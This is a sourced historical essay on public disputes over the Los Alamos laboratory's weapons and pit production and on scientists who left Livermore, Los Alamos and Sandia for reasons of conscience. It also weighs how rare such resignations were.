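Pueblo Indian nations and Hispanic communities surround the laboratory. An article in New Politics describes thousands of service workers driving from the valley to earn a living "up on the hill." A family in these communities might want the laboratory to keep hiring and also worry about its waste.

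In *The Nuclear Borderlands* (2006), the anthropologist Joseph Masco extended Gusterson's comparison of weapons scientists and protesters to include the Pueblo nations and the Nuevomexicanos, the region's long-established Hispanic population. He examined how each group argued over the meaning of "national security." *An Uncannily Good Read* (2014), a blogger's summary of the book, begins with the Los Alamos scientists, who must look after aging weapons that they can never test. It also explains "nuclear uncanny," Masco's term for the eerie feeling that radiation evokes. A weapons designer and a neighbor of the laboratory could therefore both feel insecure about the same plutonium, the designer because an old warhead might not work and the neighbor because some of the metal might have escaped.

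### A laboratory that did not want to be a factory

In the early 1990s, laboratory officials and their critics both publicly opposed moving the production of pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, to Los Alamos. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado had made the pits and could produce more than 1,000 a year. It closed after federal agents raided it over suspected environmental violations, and people in northern New Mexico began to ask whether Los Alamos would take over the work.

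The Los Alamos Study Group's *Opposition from New Mexico Elected Officials, University of California, LANL, and NNSA* (2018) collects the answers officials gave to newspapers. Eugene Werka, who ran chemistry and materials at the laboratory, said in 1990 that it was a research facility and did not intend to do production. The University of California wrote that its contract "calls for research only." In August 1992 a laboratory spokesman, Bill Heimbach, repeated that Los Alamos had no interest in production but admitted that the Department of Energy would make the final decision.

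The officials gave practical reasons, including the hazards to workers and the environment. Richard Mah, who managed the laboratory's planning for a reorganized weapons complex, added that a factory would need extreme security, which would discourage private companies from working with the laboratory. He also feared that it would take money and people away from weapons research. Mah agreed with the protesters about the factory, but they also wanted to end the weapons research he was trying to protect.

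The quotations come from named officials speaking at the time, though the Study Group had an obvious interest in choosing ones that would later embarrass the laboratory. Some officials were candid about how little they controlled. Paul Cunningham, a program manager for nuclear materials, said in 1994 that the laboratory would oppose large-scale production but that he couldn't guarantee it would never happen there.

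Staff still feared in 2005 that Los Alamos would become a manufacturing site. Gusterson, who visited that year as a change of management approached, told *The New York Times* that he had never seen morale so low. Many staff talked about early retirement. He thought it mattered to young PhDs that they worked for the University of California and not a "bomb shop." The scientists were worried about their status and the quality of their science, and Gusterson did not report that they had come to doubt deterrence.

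According to Greg Mello, director of the Los Alamos Study Group, nobody at the 2006 public hearings on quadrupling pit production defended the plan. The few speakers from Los Alamos were mostly retired or worked elsewhere. Lab employees may have stayed silent because they disliked the plan, feared annoying their managers, or had heard enough from activists.

### Taking turns at a hearing

In June 1995, the Department of Energy held meetings in Los Alamos and Albuquerque on its plans for the weapons complex, which could bring pit production to Los Alamos. It declined to hold one in Santa Fe because it had no facility there. The city and its congressman, Bill Richardson, sponsored their own hearing on 5 August, the day before the fiftieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Study Group helped run it.

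In the Los Alamos newspaper article *Santa Fe mayor calls Los Alamos "island of paranoia and privilege"*, Shankland (1995) reported an attack by the mayor, Debbie Jaramillo. She wanted the laboratory to turn from weapons to environmental cleanup and arms control, and much of her complaint concerned its treatment of the region. She told another reporter that it should promote more Hispanics and other people of color to management. A city council resolution also objected that the laboratory paid no gross receipts tax to the state and had a record of breaking environmental laws.

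George Chandler, a physicist in the weapons testing division who was also the town's municipal judge, came to support the plan. The organizers told him that people from Santa Fe would speak first, since Los Alamos had already had a meeting. He called them "a bunch of damned hypocrites" for complaining about exclusion and then silencing their opponents. "We are not outlaws," he said, arguing that he and his colleagues were doing a job the federal government had given them. He added that more than 2,000 people in Santa Fe County worked for the laboratory and its contractors. If the weapons work was going somewhere, he said, it had better go to Los Alamos, where jobs were uncertain.

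Two days later the Los Alamos county council took Chandler's side. *Council hits back at SF mayor* (Schaller, 1995) quotes one councilor calling the organizers' methods the "antithesis of democracy." Another, Morris Pongratz, accused some people in Santa Fe of "Brown Shirt" tactics, though he said there were many good people there too. Jim Greenwood said he had seen the announcement and couldn't stand another "beat 'em up" meeting.

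Chandler's complaint about the order of speakers was fair, since some people from Los Alamos left before their turn. But the organizers could reply that the department had refused them a hearing altogether. Neither complaint bore on whether Los Alamos should make pits. In Santa Fe the weapons scientist had to wait for permission to speak, whereas at Livermore the laboratory decided where the demonstrators standing outside could speak.

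### The fiftieth anniversary

Livermore opened seven years after the war, so its scientists had no part in the bombing of Hiroshima. In Los Alamos, some of the people who had built the wartime bombs were still alive in 1995, and many others still living believed those bombs had saved their lives.

On 16 July 1995, the fiftieth anniversary of the first atomic bomb explosion, between 1,500 and 3,000 people went to the Trinity Site in the desert of southern New Mexico, where it had taken place. Most seem to have come to see the place (Douglas, 1995, *Apocalypse Revisited*). Military police interrupted demonstrators who tried to pray in a circle around the monument. Ed Grothus, a former laboratory machinist, put up a banner apologizing for Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

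The longer dispute was over a ten-by-fifteen-foot wall in the laboratory's Bradbury Science Museum. The Study Group had used the wall since about 1992 to show photographs of the bombs' victims, relying on the California ruling that had opened Livermore's visitors' center to critics. In the summer of 1995, a coalition of veterans and laboratory retirees demanded space on the wall, and the museum's director, John Rhoades, gave them half of it.

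The new display went up on 31 July with pictures of starving American prisoners and a Japanese soldier stabbing a bound Chinese captive. Replicas of the two bombs stood a few feet away. Paul Elkins of Los Alamos said the display showed "we were justified in using the bomb" (Parker, 1995, *Groups Unveil Dueling Exhibits*). On its own half, the Study Group hung a sign accusing the laboratory of censorship.

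Mary Riseley, the Study Group's co-director, argued that laboratory supporters didn't need the wall because the whole museum already presented their view. Rhoades replied that allocating the space by political content would violate the First Amendment. Livermore's critics had used the same principle to gain space in an official exhibition, and it now helped laboratory retirees gain access to the space critics used at Los Alamos. Riseley was right that the museum favored the laboratory, since the group's photographs were its only display of what the bombs had done to people. But once the museum had opened the wall to outsiders, it could not easily justify excluding some of them for agreeing with the laboratory.

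Visitors continued the argument in a comment book. A former laboratory worker dismissed the Study Group's display as "a bunch of buffalo chips" and added, "They started it. We finished it." A chaplain who had once worked on the bombs wrote about refusing for a long time to look at them. When several hundred veterans of the unit that dropped the bombs visited on 8 August, Peichen Sgro, a laboratory employee, was waiting with a sign welcoming them. She had escaped from China as a baby during the Japanese occupation, so she had personal reasons to be grateful to them.

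Scientists who defended 1945 did not always defend every later weapon. Three Manhattan Project veterans told Armijo (1995), in *Scientists: Reduce Arsenal*, that the United States now had too many nuclear weapons. One of them, Raemer Schreiber, thought the country could go below the planned 3,000. None wanted to give them all up, and all thought the huge Cold War arsenal had been neither immoral nor unnecessary. John Manley, from the same generation, had judged his successors more severely. In an extract in Los Alamos Study Group's *True Scientists Seek Truth*, he told Rosenthal that people who ignored the moral consequences of weapons work were not even being good scientists.

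The protest on the anniversary itself drew only about 30 people, who gathered at Ashley Pond, a park in Los Alamos, to meditate and talk. The Study Group had turned down a promoter's offer of a rally with Bonnie Raitt, Jackson Browne and other musicians, partly because it worried about how the town's residents would react. The laboratory put on extra guards for the protest. Its annual security exercise that July had featured an imaginary activist who poured radioactive material on herself.

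### The statue that Los Alamos refused

Children in Albuquerque raised money for a peace statue and wanted to place it in Los Alamos as a companion to a children's memorial in Hiroshima. High Country News' *Peace gets no chance* reports that 41,379 children around the world contributed $20,000. The county council turned them down, and several teenagers left the meeting in tears. Council members said the park might become a gathering place for "peaceniks" and that a plaque on the statue might express anti-war sentiments.

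Estrada, in *Children's Peace Statue finds a new home*, dates the refusal to 1995 and says the council refused again in 2001. He reports that more than 90,000 children took part, a figure that probably includes contributions made after the first vote. Neither account gives the vote tally. The statue stood in Santa Fe for many years and moved to the children's museum there in February 2012.

The refusal came from elected officials, so it should not be treated as the opinion of weapons scientists. But it fits what Pongratz said just before the Hiroshima anniversary, when he advised anyone who wanted to promote peace "just to forget these things." He thought that dwelling on the past led to wars like the one in Bosnia. His advice was odd given that the town has a museum full of bomb replicas, although he may have meant that people should forget only their grievances.

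A similar disagreement arose in 2018, when the Los Alamos Historical Museum postponed a traveling exhibition from Japan because of its call to abolish nuclear weapons. Voice of America's *US Museum Stalls Hiroshima Exhibit Over Nuke Weapon Ban Push* reports that the museum wanted the parties to settle their differences over the theme first.

### Billboards for recruits

After a few years of post-Cold War openness, the laboratory became harder for activists to enter. *The Billboard Campaign* (Masco 2005) attributes this to the secrecy that followed a series of security scandals. The Study Group responded in 1998 by renting billboards along the roads from Albuquerque's airport toward Santa Fe and Los Alamos. The first welcomed drivers to "America's Nuclear Weapons Colony."

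Mello told Masco that the intended audience included politicians, laboratory managers and especially recruits on their way to job interviews. Recruits had not yet learned the laboratory's way of thinking about weapons, so this was a sensible time to reach them. Masco doesn't report that any recruits turned back.

Another billboard said that New Mexico ranked first in both nuclear weapons and poverty and asked whether this was a coincidence. It challenged Chandler's argument that the laboratory was good for the region because it provided jobs. Mello believed that reliance on federal weapons money had kept other industries from developing. The state's poverty doesn't prove this, since New Mexico might have been even poorer without the laboratory. Still, the billboard gave "security" an economic meaning unrelated to the Russians.

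### Making pits again

In 2007 Los Alamos made the country's first plutonium pit fit for the stockpile since Rocky Flats closed. By 2013, when James Doyle published his article against nuclear weapons, managers were seeking a new plutonium factory. The laboratory is now the country's only pit producer, and the government wants it to make many more pits.

About 130 people attended a hearing in Santa Fe on 14 May 2026, with another 100 online, and almost all of them opposed making nuclear pits nearby. The hearing resulted from a January 2025 settlement of a lawsuit by Nuclear Watch New Mexico and other groups. Santa Fe New Mexican's *Plan to increase nuclear pit production at Los Alamos lab* (2026) reports that dozens of people raised concerns about water, health and waste. In its draft study, the government considered making between 30 and 80 pits a year at Los Alamos, though it described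 the top rate as unsustainable. Every option included some production, and one speaker asked why there was no option of making none.

Earlier that month Mark Davis, the laboratory's deputy director for operations, had explained the work to the county council largely as a matter of scheduling. He said a second plant in South Carolina would not be making pits within the next decade, so Los Alamos would have to make them alone for now. The laboratory was already running around the clock and considering production seven days a week. Officials in the early 1990s, by contrast, had talked about why Los Alamos should not be a factory.

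Employees told Scoles that the bombs must always explode when they are supposed to and never otherwise, a rule they shorten to "always, never." They also said that nuclear weapons prevent large wars, though Scoles calls deterrence a belief that nobody can test. She found "eerily similar language" at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The employees may have been speaking out of habit or giving considered opinions, but today's staff seem to justify their work much as Gusterson's interviewees did.

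The critics disagree about pits. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue that the government is cutting corners on safety to solve a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. Horwath (2026) reports in *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study* that Nuclear Watch has sued for a withheld government study of pit production. Mello, who had opposed production at Los Alamos for more than thirty years, thought the May hearing resembled "a time capsule of the 1990s." In a comment under the newspaper's report, he wrote that Congress was certain to build a pit plant somewhere, and that activists should argue about where and how many and should not treat the government's nuclear agency as the enemy.

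John Wester, the Archbishop of Santa Fe, has continued to press the larger demand. In Democracy Now!'s *Amid New Nuclear Arms Race* (2026), he said, "This is where it started," and asked why it could not also end there. The Study Group had put almost the same words on a billboard two decades earlier. KSFR's *Anti-nuclear weapon 'peace pilgrimage' delegation visits Los Alamos, atomic bomb birthplace* (2026) shows Wester speaking to a "peace pilgrimage" in Los Alamos on 4 December 2026, beside a statue of Mary that had burned at Nagasaki.

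### How different was Livermore?

The clearest documented difference between Los Alamos and Livermore is the memory of the war. Retired staff in Los Alamos defended the bombing of two cities, whereas Kahn, May and Brown at Livermore defended weapons that nobody had used. In New Mexico, local governments were also divided, with the county council backing the laboratory and Santa Fe's council opposing its plans. Los Alamos also makes plutonium pits, so critics there can oppose a production site. Livermore's part is research, though *Environmental group opposes increased plutonium research at LLNL* (Strzemp, 2026) shows activists there fighting the same federal plan.

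Protests in Los Alamos appear to have been smaller than those at Livermore. The 1995 vigil drew 30 people, and a few hundred came each August in later years, according to New Politics. More than 1,000 people protested at Livermore in August 2003. But the Study Group had deliberately kept the 1995 vigil quiet, and nobody has published counts for both places over the same years.

Living in an isolated company town plausibly made Los Alamos scientists more defensive, but this is not established. Chandler's anger fits this idea, but he was angry about the order of speakers, and a Livermore physicist might have reacted the same way. Gusterson found Los Alamos somewhat more Republican, which could also have affected how its staff saw protesters. Hispanic and Pueblo employees may have resented demonstrators who threatened their jobs, or shared their concern about the waste. The 1995 newspaper reports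 don't show which, because the laboratory people they quote on the protests are mostly physicists, retirees and spokesmen.

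## Who left weapons work, and why

At least eight people who left Livermore, Los Alamos or Sandia became publicly known for leaving, or for what they said about nuclear weapons afterwards. Only some of them left because they had come to think the work itself was wrong. Others left after quarrels with management, and Theodore Taylor, the best-known designer among them, turned against the bomb years after he had stopped designing it.

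### Theodore Taylor and Ed Grothus

Taylor was in his twenties when he designed the Super Oralloy Bomb at Los Alamos, which had about 25 times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. He had twice failed his oral exams for a doctorate at Berkeley before a professor found him the job. But he was good at asking why a design should stop where it did, and he loved the work. In an interview published as Sheff's *Theodore B. Taylor*, he compared it to being hooked on cocaine. At the time he justified the work as deterrence, writing to his parents that if most people didn't realize atomic bombs had made war unbearable, the answer was to build one that "will leave no doubt in anyone's mind."

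He left Los Alamos in 1956 for General Atomic in San Diego, where he helped to design research reactors and a sixteen-story spacecraft to be propelled by nuclear explosions. He still believed in deterrence. In 1964 he took a Pentagon job running tests of nuclear weapons' effects on equipment, buildings and people, and his new clearance let him ask about almost anything. He learned for the first time how many weapons the country had and what the military proposed to do with them. The chiefs of staff had not known how vulnerable some of their own missiles were until he told them. At a plant in New York State he saw enough plutonium "to arm a small nation" in a shack near a fence that anybody could have vaulted. The only guard was an elderly man with a pistol, about 300 yards away.

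Taylor spent a year pressing for better safeguards inside the government, went public in 1966, and eventually campaigned for the elimination of nuclear weapons. Gusterson thought successful tests led designers to feel that people could control the bomb. Taylor's story fits that idea, because he lost his confidence when he saw how people handled the weapons and their ingredients away from the test site. He did not tell Sheff that protesters had influenced him, and much of what alarmed him was classified information that they weren't cleared to see.

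His opinions seem to have changed before his feelings about the victims did. On his first day in the Soviet Union, he stood among wedding parties in Red Square and started crying. He had remembered a day in 1950 when he drew circles on aerial photographs of Moscow to show what his bomb would destroy, and was disappointed that the circles did not cover the whole city.

It is less clear why Ed Grothus, who put up the banner apologizing for Hiroshima at the Trinity Site in 1995, left weapons work. He worked at Los Alamos from 1949 to 1969 and liked to describe his job as "making better bombs." Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *News Update 2/20/09* (2009), an obituary notice from a New Mexico activist group, links his departure to a growing awareness of the horrors of nuclear weapons. A local obituary reposted on the blog LANL: The Rest of the Story (2009) says he increased his anti-nuclear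 activities after he left, which implies that he had begun them while he still worked there. But both obituaries say he "retired," and neither mentions a protest or a letter of resignation. He had probably turned against the work by the time he left, but that doesn't establish that he left because of it.

Grothus then stayed in Los Alamos for forty years. He filled an old grocery store with equipment the laboratory had thrown out, called it the Black Hole, and sold the equipment there among peace slogans. Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group thought Grothus's humor let him raise subjects that would otherwise have been too tense for anyone in town to handle. When they met, Grothus would tell Mello that they weren't reaching everybody yet and ask how they could do better. After Grothus died, the laboratory's spokesman, Jeff Berger, called him "engaged and engaging," while noting that he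 had sometimes directed his outspokenness at the laboratory.

### Peter Hagelstein

Peter Hagelstein's was the most public departure from Livermore, but he refused to explain it. He had arrived in 1975 as a 20-year-old graduate student who wanted to build an X-ray laser for looking at cells and molecules inside the body. When he saw the barbed wire and armed guards, he guessed that the laboratory worked on weapons and nearly left, but he met interesting people and stayed. In November 1980, a nuclear test appeared to show that his design for a bomb-driven laser was much more powerful than a colleague's. The result helped persuade Edward Teller to lobby Washington for a space-based missile defense.

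Hagelstein also went back to the laser he had come to build. By July 1984 the laboratory had a version that worked without a bomb, so he had found peaceful research to do inside Livermore two years before he left. But he remained involved with the weapon. *Curriculum Vitae for Peter L. Hagelstein* lists him as a principal scientist of the X-ray laser program from 1981 until 1986.

His colleagues disagreed about why he quit. An Associated Press story, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Project Dealt Blow as Key Scientist Quits*, collected their explanations shortly before he moved to a teaching and non-military research post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT):

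| Who was speaking | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Colleagues at MIT | He disliked the management style at Livermore, was troubled about weapons research and wanted to return to a university |
| Richard Adler, associate head of his new department at MIT | Weapons work had troubled him in the past, but he had overcome that |
| Steve Maxon, senior physicist in Livermore's X-ray laser program | Moral objections probably had little to do with it, since he was interested in both the laboratory and the underground experiments |

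Maxon worked on the program that Hagelstein was leaving and would naturally prefer to think that his friend had no moral objection to it, while some of the MIT colleagues may have been equally glad to think that he did. Adler's opinion deserves more weight because he knew about Hagelstein's earlier qualms and still didn't give them as the reason for leaving. Nobody who spoke to the reporter claimed that conscience was the only motive.

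The way he left suggests strain. According to an extract in The Scientist's *So They Say*, he sold his house, telephoned the laboratory to say that he had the flu, and went into hiding. A man who wanted to make a moral statement would hardly have left like that. He may have feared being talked out of it, or just wanted to avoid a scene. He became an associate professor without tenure at MIT, so he gave up some security by leaving.

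Hagelstein was at Livermore during both mass blockades. A close friend's activism against nuclear weapons may also have put pressure on him, but none of the colleagues quoted in 1986 mentioned it. Broad's *Star Warriors* cannot settle the question because it came out in 1985, before he left. Much later, according to his curriculum vitae, he had an office at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, so he evidently did not avoid all military institutions permanently. His reasons for leaving are best classed as mixed. They included doubts about weapons, but how much those doubts mattered is unknown.

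### Roy Woodruff

Roy Woodruff, the head of Livermore's weapons programs, resigned over the same laser, but for a different reason. He had been at the laboratory for 21 years. When Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood went to Washington in 1981 to promote the X-ray laser, Woodruff went along to make sure they didn't oversell it. They oversold it anyway in the following years, and he resigned in October 1985 after his attempts to correct the record failed.

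Hardman writes that Woodruff left Livermore at that point for a job at Los Alamos, after a spell of menial work in a "windowless cubbyhole." The order of events is probably wrong, because a newspaper article Hardman cites about his departure dates from 1990. More likely, Woodruff gave up his post in 1985, spent the intervening years in the cubbyhole, and then moved to Los Alamos.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on the affair, but five of the eight scientists it interviewed complained that the report misrepresented them. Livermore's managers, but not Woodruff, had seen a draft before publication, and Wood supplied the longest comments on it. One of the three auditors then took a better-paid job at Livermore. In March 1989 a congressional subcommittee arranged to interview fifty people about whether Teller and Wood had exaggerated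 and whether the laboratory had punished Woodruff. The university's lawyers reached some of the witnesses first, and the subcommittee's chairman accused the university of obstruction.

Woodruff objected to false claims about one nuclear weapon, not to the country having such weapons, and he was content to go on working at the other laboratory that designed them. His case shows what a senior insider could expect if he raised a factual objection. A junior employee with moral objections might well have concluded that it was wiser to leave quietly.

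### Donald King and Andreas Toupadakis

Donald King, the Livermore administrator who thought that most of his colleagues had never considered the morality of their jobs, didn't exempt himself. In the passage from *Nuclear Rites* that LASG reprints, he says that he, like them, came because he needed work and the pay was good. He quit some time before the book appeared in 1996 and joined the anti-nuclear movement. The passage doesn't give his reasons for leaving, but conscience is the most likely one, given what he did next and what he thought his colleagues had neglected.

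Andreas Toupadakis, a chemist born in Greece, resigned from Livermore's weapons program on 31 January 2000. He had earlier worked at Los Alamos, where he saw people mishandle plutonium several times. He moved to Livermore in August 1998 to do environmental work, believing that the country was dismantling its weapons and needed help burying the waste. His managers instead assigned him to stockpile stewardship and expected him to help maintain the weapons.

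Toupadakis refused, and looked for an environmental or nonproliferation project in the same laboratory. He came to think that this was an illusion. In a statement quoted in Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *Scientist quits Lawrence Livermore Lab and Condemns Nuclear Weapons*, he said that "all work at Livermore Lab is directly or indirectly related to weapons." His open letter asked secretaries, technicians and custodians, as well as scientists, to withhold their skills. He shared and acted on the view of a Sandia engineer Rosenthal had met, who held that even the man who delivered the mail was responsible for the bomb.

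In his account, he doesn't credit any demonstrator with changing his mind. Activists did publicize his decision, and they may have shaped how people understood it. A year later, Tri-Valley CAREs said he had left in protest against both the construction of the National Ignition Facility and the stewardship program. When he resigned, he said that he could not work on developing or maintaining nuclear weapons. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Lawrence Livermore Lab Scientist Quits over Weapons Work* (2001) dates the resignation to January 2001, a year too late.

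A month after he resigned, he was teaching part-time for a small fraction of his old salary and had no health insurance, according to *Scientist's Resignation Raises Questions About Nuclear Policy*, an Institute for Public Accuracy notice offering him to journalists for interviews. In it, he says that scientists are enticed into comfortable positions, come to depend on the security, and end up "playing tricks on their own minds" to justify staying. He wanted the laboratories to obtain informed consent from the people they hired. Taylor, by then in his seventies, applauded him.

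Jacqueline Cabasso, who ran the Western States Legal Foundation, a disarmament group in California, said in the same notice that no scientist in the prime of his career had before left a well-paid permanent post in the weapons program "to wholeheartedly join the peace movement." Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety reported more cautiously that activists thought the case rare and perhaps unprecedented. Neither King nor Taylor is a counterexample, because King was an administrator and Taylor turned against the weapons long after he left the laboratory. Cabasso had every reason to remember other scientists who had joined her side and couldn't name one, though she could hardly have known about everyone who had left.

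### Isaac Trotts

A second resignation followed in a little over a year. Isaac Trotts, a 25-year-old programmer, had joined Livermore in the autumn of 2000 on a salary of $85,000 to work on ways of displaying simulated nuclear explosions. He was uneasy about taking the job but reassured himself that he would be helping to keep old warheads from exploding by accident or polluting the environment, according to two newspaper reports that Marylia Kelley (2001) circulated as *Chronicle+Herald/LLNL scientist quits weapons work*. By his account, when he asked at his interview what stockpile stewardship involved, he was told that nobody was developing new weapons.

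After he started, he looked up stockpile stewardship on the web and found the sites of several watchdog groups that questioned its purpose. He also read Department of Energy documents on warhead modifications that Tri-Valley CAREs had obtained. In February 2001 he came across a 1999 State Department report on the B61, a bomb the laboratories had modified to burrow into the ground before exploding. According to the report, the supercomputing program that employed him had "greatly assisted in the design and certification process." He called this the smoking gun and resigned two days later.

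The laboratory denied deceiving anyone. David Schwoegler, a spokesman, said that recruiters would tell any scientist in unclassified terms what the job would eventually involve, and that Trotts would have had the chance to ask questions. He added that Trotts did not yet have a security clearance. He said that Los Alamos had carried out the B61 work, though some Livermore scientists in the program did help with such modifications, which was no secret. A laboratory spokesman also told the San Francisco Chronicle that Livermore had stopped developing new weapons in 1992 and that modifications did not change a warhead's nuclear components.

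Both sides could be telling the truth. The laboratory counted a weapon as new only if its nuclear components were new, and by that definition "no new weapons" was accurate. A recruit who heard the phrase alongside talk of safety and reliability would not have guessed that an old bomb was getting a new military use. Still, according to Tri-Valley CAREs' *Livermore Lab Scientist Quits, Calls Lab Deceptive* (2001), Trotts's group was called the Visual Interactive Environment for Weapons Simulation, and that name should have given him some idea. He conceded to reporters that he might have been more than a little naive.

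Toupadakis had made much the same complaint, that nobody had adequately told him what he would be doing. The laboratory's general answer about recruiting would apply to him too, but less well, because he believed he had taken an environmental job and was then assigned to a weapons program. That is a bigger surprise than learning that one's weapons program is more ambitious than advertised.

Of all the people who left, Trotts had the clearest contact with the laboratory's critics beforehand. He came to them by looking for information, which they had collected, rather than through a blockade, and the document that convinced him to leave came from the government. He was also unusually open to persuasion, because he had been at Livermore for about five months, had doubts before he arrived, and had not been through the clearance and apprenticeship that bound other recruits to the laboratory.

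Trotts announced his resignation on 15 March 2001 in Livermore's visitors' center, which critics had won the right to use through the courts. Toupadakis came to support him and predicted that others would follow. Trotts and Tri-Valley CAREs planned to visit universities and scientific associations to counter the laboratory's recruiting.

### A bishop asks workers to leave

These people all made up their own minds, so their cases can't show what would have happened if someone with moral authority had asked a whole workforce to quit. The closest thing to a test came in 1981 at the Pantex plant near Amarillo, Texas, which assembles the country's nuclear warheads and employed about 2,400 people at the time, according to The Texas Observer (1981). Leroy Matthiesen, the Catholic bishop of Amarillo, urged the workers to consider leaving.

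Matthiesen had been pastor of the parish that contains the Pantex plant for most of the 1970s, and he had paid the plant little attention. When parishioners told him they had qualms about working there, he tried to reassure them and referred them to the man who was then the bishop. In *Let's drop the bomb*, an essay U.S. Catholic published shortly after his death in 2010, he recalled what changed his mind. Soon after he became bishop in 1980, a nun challenged him to condemn the plant, and he hesitated. In February 1981 police arrested six people, including a priest named Larry Rosebaugh, for climbing the plant's outer fence. Matthiesen was stunned, visited Rosebaugh in jail, and "found a saintly man." Then a deacon who worked at the plant came with his wife to ask whether the job was morally acceptable. That August the White House approved assembly of the neutron bomb at Pantex.

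The bishop's statement was mostly an argument against that decision. He told The Texas Observer that the Church had once relied on the doctrine of just war, which allows people to defend themselves against unjust aggression, but that there was no defense against weapons like these. One sentence of the statement urged people who helped to produce and stockpile neutron bombs to think about their part in it, give up the work and look for peaceful jobs. In 2010 Matthiesen remembered it as an appeal to everyone who made or deployed nuclear weapons. The 1981 wording was narrower, so a worker who handled other warheads could have decided it didn't apply to him.

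The appeal attracted reporters from around the world, and the other Catholic bishops of Texas unanimously backed it. A fund was also available to support workers who resigned. Only one did, according to the scholarly article *Cold War Anxieties, Patriotism, and Religious Antinuclearism in the Texas Panhandle*. That is about 0.04 percent of the workforce.

The article attributes the poor response to money and pride. Pantex paid well, and many people in the area thought working there served the country. Some accused Matthiesen of being a Russian spy. At a public meeting in 2000, a former machinist said she was still proud to have helped keep the peace through deterrence, even though she had fallen ill and believed the plant had then tried to get rid of her.

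Pantex is a flawed test of moral appeals. Most churchgoers around Amarillo were evangelical Protestants, who had no particular reason to obey a Catholic bishop. Nobody seems to have counted the Catholics at the plant, but if one worker in ten was Catholic, Matthiesen was addressing about 240 people rather than 2,400. One resignation among 240 is still very few. Assembly workers in a small city would also have struggled to find another job that paid as well. Matthiesen asked them to resign a few weeks after the government announced a new bomb, which gave them little time to think it over. Someone who left two or three years later, partly because of him, might therefore not appear in the total.

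The earlier protest affected Matthiesen more than his appeal affected the workers. Matthiesen, a sympathetic clergyman, went to the jail and talked to Rosebaugh himself. According to Matthiesen, some people later credited the Texas bishops' support for him with helping to bring about the American bishops' letter of 1983.

Not all Catholics who disapproved of nuclear weapons thought that the people who made them should quit. In 2010 U.S. Catholic surveyed 197 readers and website visitors, and 60 percent agreed that it was fundamentally immoral for a country to possess nuclear weapons. Some respondents said Catholics in weapons work should find a morally acceptable job, while others suggested that they keep up the good work or change careers once the economy improved.

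### How rare were resignations of conscience?

King, Toupadakis and Trotts are the three named people who, as far as anyone can tell, left Livermore chiefly because they thought the work was wrong. That is one for every 2,500 of the laboratory's 7,500 employees in 1982, or one for every 1,875 if Hagelstein is counted as a fourth. These figures exclude Grothus, who worked at Los Alamos, and the physicist Thomas Grissom, who left Sandia.

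The true rate among everyone who worked at the laboratory was lower, because the three did not all leave in the same year and many more than 7,500 people worked there between the blockades and 2001. The figure matches the one for Pantex only by coincidence, since the numbers are so small that one more resignation at Pantex would have doubled its rate.

None of the three designed bombs. King was an administrator, Toupadakis a chemist, and Trotts a programmer who hadn't received his clearance. Hagelstein is the only weapons designer who might belong with them, and his reasons for leaving are the most disputed. The two whose departure dates are known left in 2000 and 2001, when the Cold War was over and the crowds at the gate were far smaller. No named scientist resigned from Livermore for reasons of conscience in 1982 or 1983, when police were arresting demonstrators there by the hundred.

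Three is still a minimum. The public knows about Toupadakis and Trotts because activist groups wrote press releases for them. If an employee felt as they did but told his managers he wanted a change and went to an electronics company, there would be no record of his objections. He would have had good reasons to be discreet, since his friends still worked at the laboratory and only his former colleagues could vouch for years of secret work. Hagelstein wouldn't give a reason even when reporters asked.

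The record could be missing many such people. Suppose, using invented but modest numbers, that 2 percent of Livermore's staff, or 150 people, left in an ordinary year. That would be 3,000 people over two decades. If one in a hundred of them left mainly for moral reasons, there would have been thirty such resignations, ten times as many as anyone has named. Nobody has published exit interviews that would show whether thirty is too high or too low.

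Other people acted on their consciences without resigning. The young Sandia engineer who turned down his dream job because the research would go into bombs stayed where he was. People who refuse a first offer from a weapons laboratory can't be counted among those who left, because they never joined. There may be a great many of them, and they are the people a university demonstration or a billboard on the road from the airport would be most likely to influence.

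Employees could also move to other projects. Livermore did research on energy, medicine and the environment, and a scientist who transferred from weapons work to one of those programs would not appear in any list of departures. Toupadakis tried this and decided that it did not free him from weapons work, but someone less strict might have been satisfied. The scientist in *Nuclear Rites* who crouched in terror at an above-ground explosion eventually gave up weapons work, but is not among the named resignations.

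A few insiders joined the critics even more quietly, without having to resign. Marylia Kelley, in Physics Today, counted a Sandia computer scientist and a Livermore retiree among the founders of Tri-Valley CAREs.

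## Whether protest strengthened commitment or caused doubt

Most people who worked at Livermore during the blockades of 1982 and 1983 kept working there, and the few departures are weak evidence of how protest affected those who stayed. It might have strengthened their commitment, given them private doubts or had no effect. It might also have changed how they justified their work, or which projects they chose, without changing their opinion of nuclear weapons. One person could have several of these reactions, such as doubt soon after a blockade and stronger commitment months later.

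### Evidence for each effect

Nobody published surveys of employees from before and after a blockade, which would show whether protest strengthened commitment, or counts of employees who volunteered to defend the laboratory in public, which might. The clearest testimony that it did is Paul Brown's statement that the demonstrations made him and his colleagues think harder about ethics, and that this reinforced their convictions. He wrote it more than five years after the last mass blockade, and it is weak evidence about the secretaries, machinists and junior physicists who were delayed by the same blockades.

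Private doubt would show up in diaries, confidential interviews or an unusual number of transfers out of weapons work. The closest evidence on record is a MIT News report of distress among Christian scientists when churches criticized the laboratory. But an accusation can distress someone who is certain it is false, so the report doesn't establish that these scientists doubted their work. Scientists who described misgivings usually attributed them to something other than protest, such as an above-ground explosion or, in Theodore Taylor's case, badly guarded plutonium.

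Indifference to protest leaves the least evidence, because people seldom write down what they did not notice. Donald King, the administrator who quit, had the impression that most of his colleagues were indifferent. Laura McNamara, an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos from 1997, reports in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) that the weapons staff worried about retirement, recruiting and the loss of old skills. She doesn't mention demonstrators among their concerns, but she was studying how the laboratory kept its expertise, so she may never have asked about protest.

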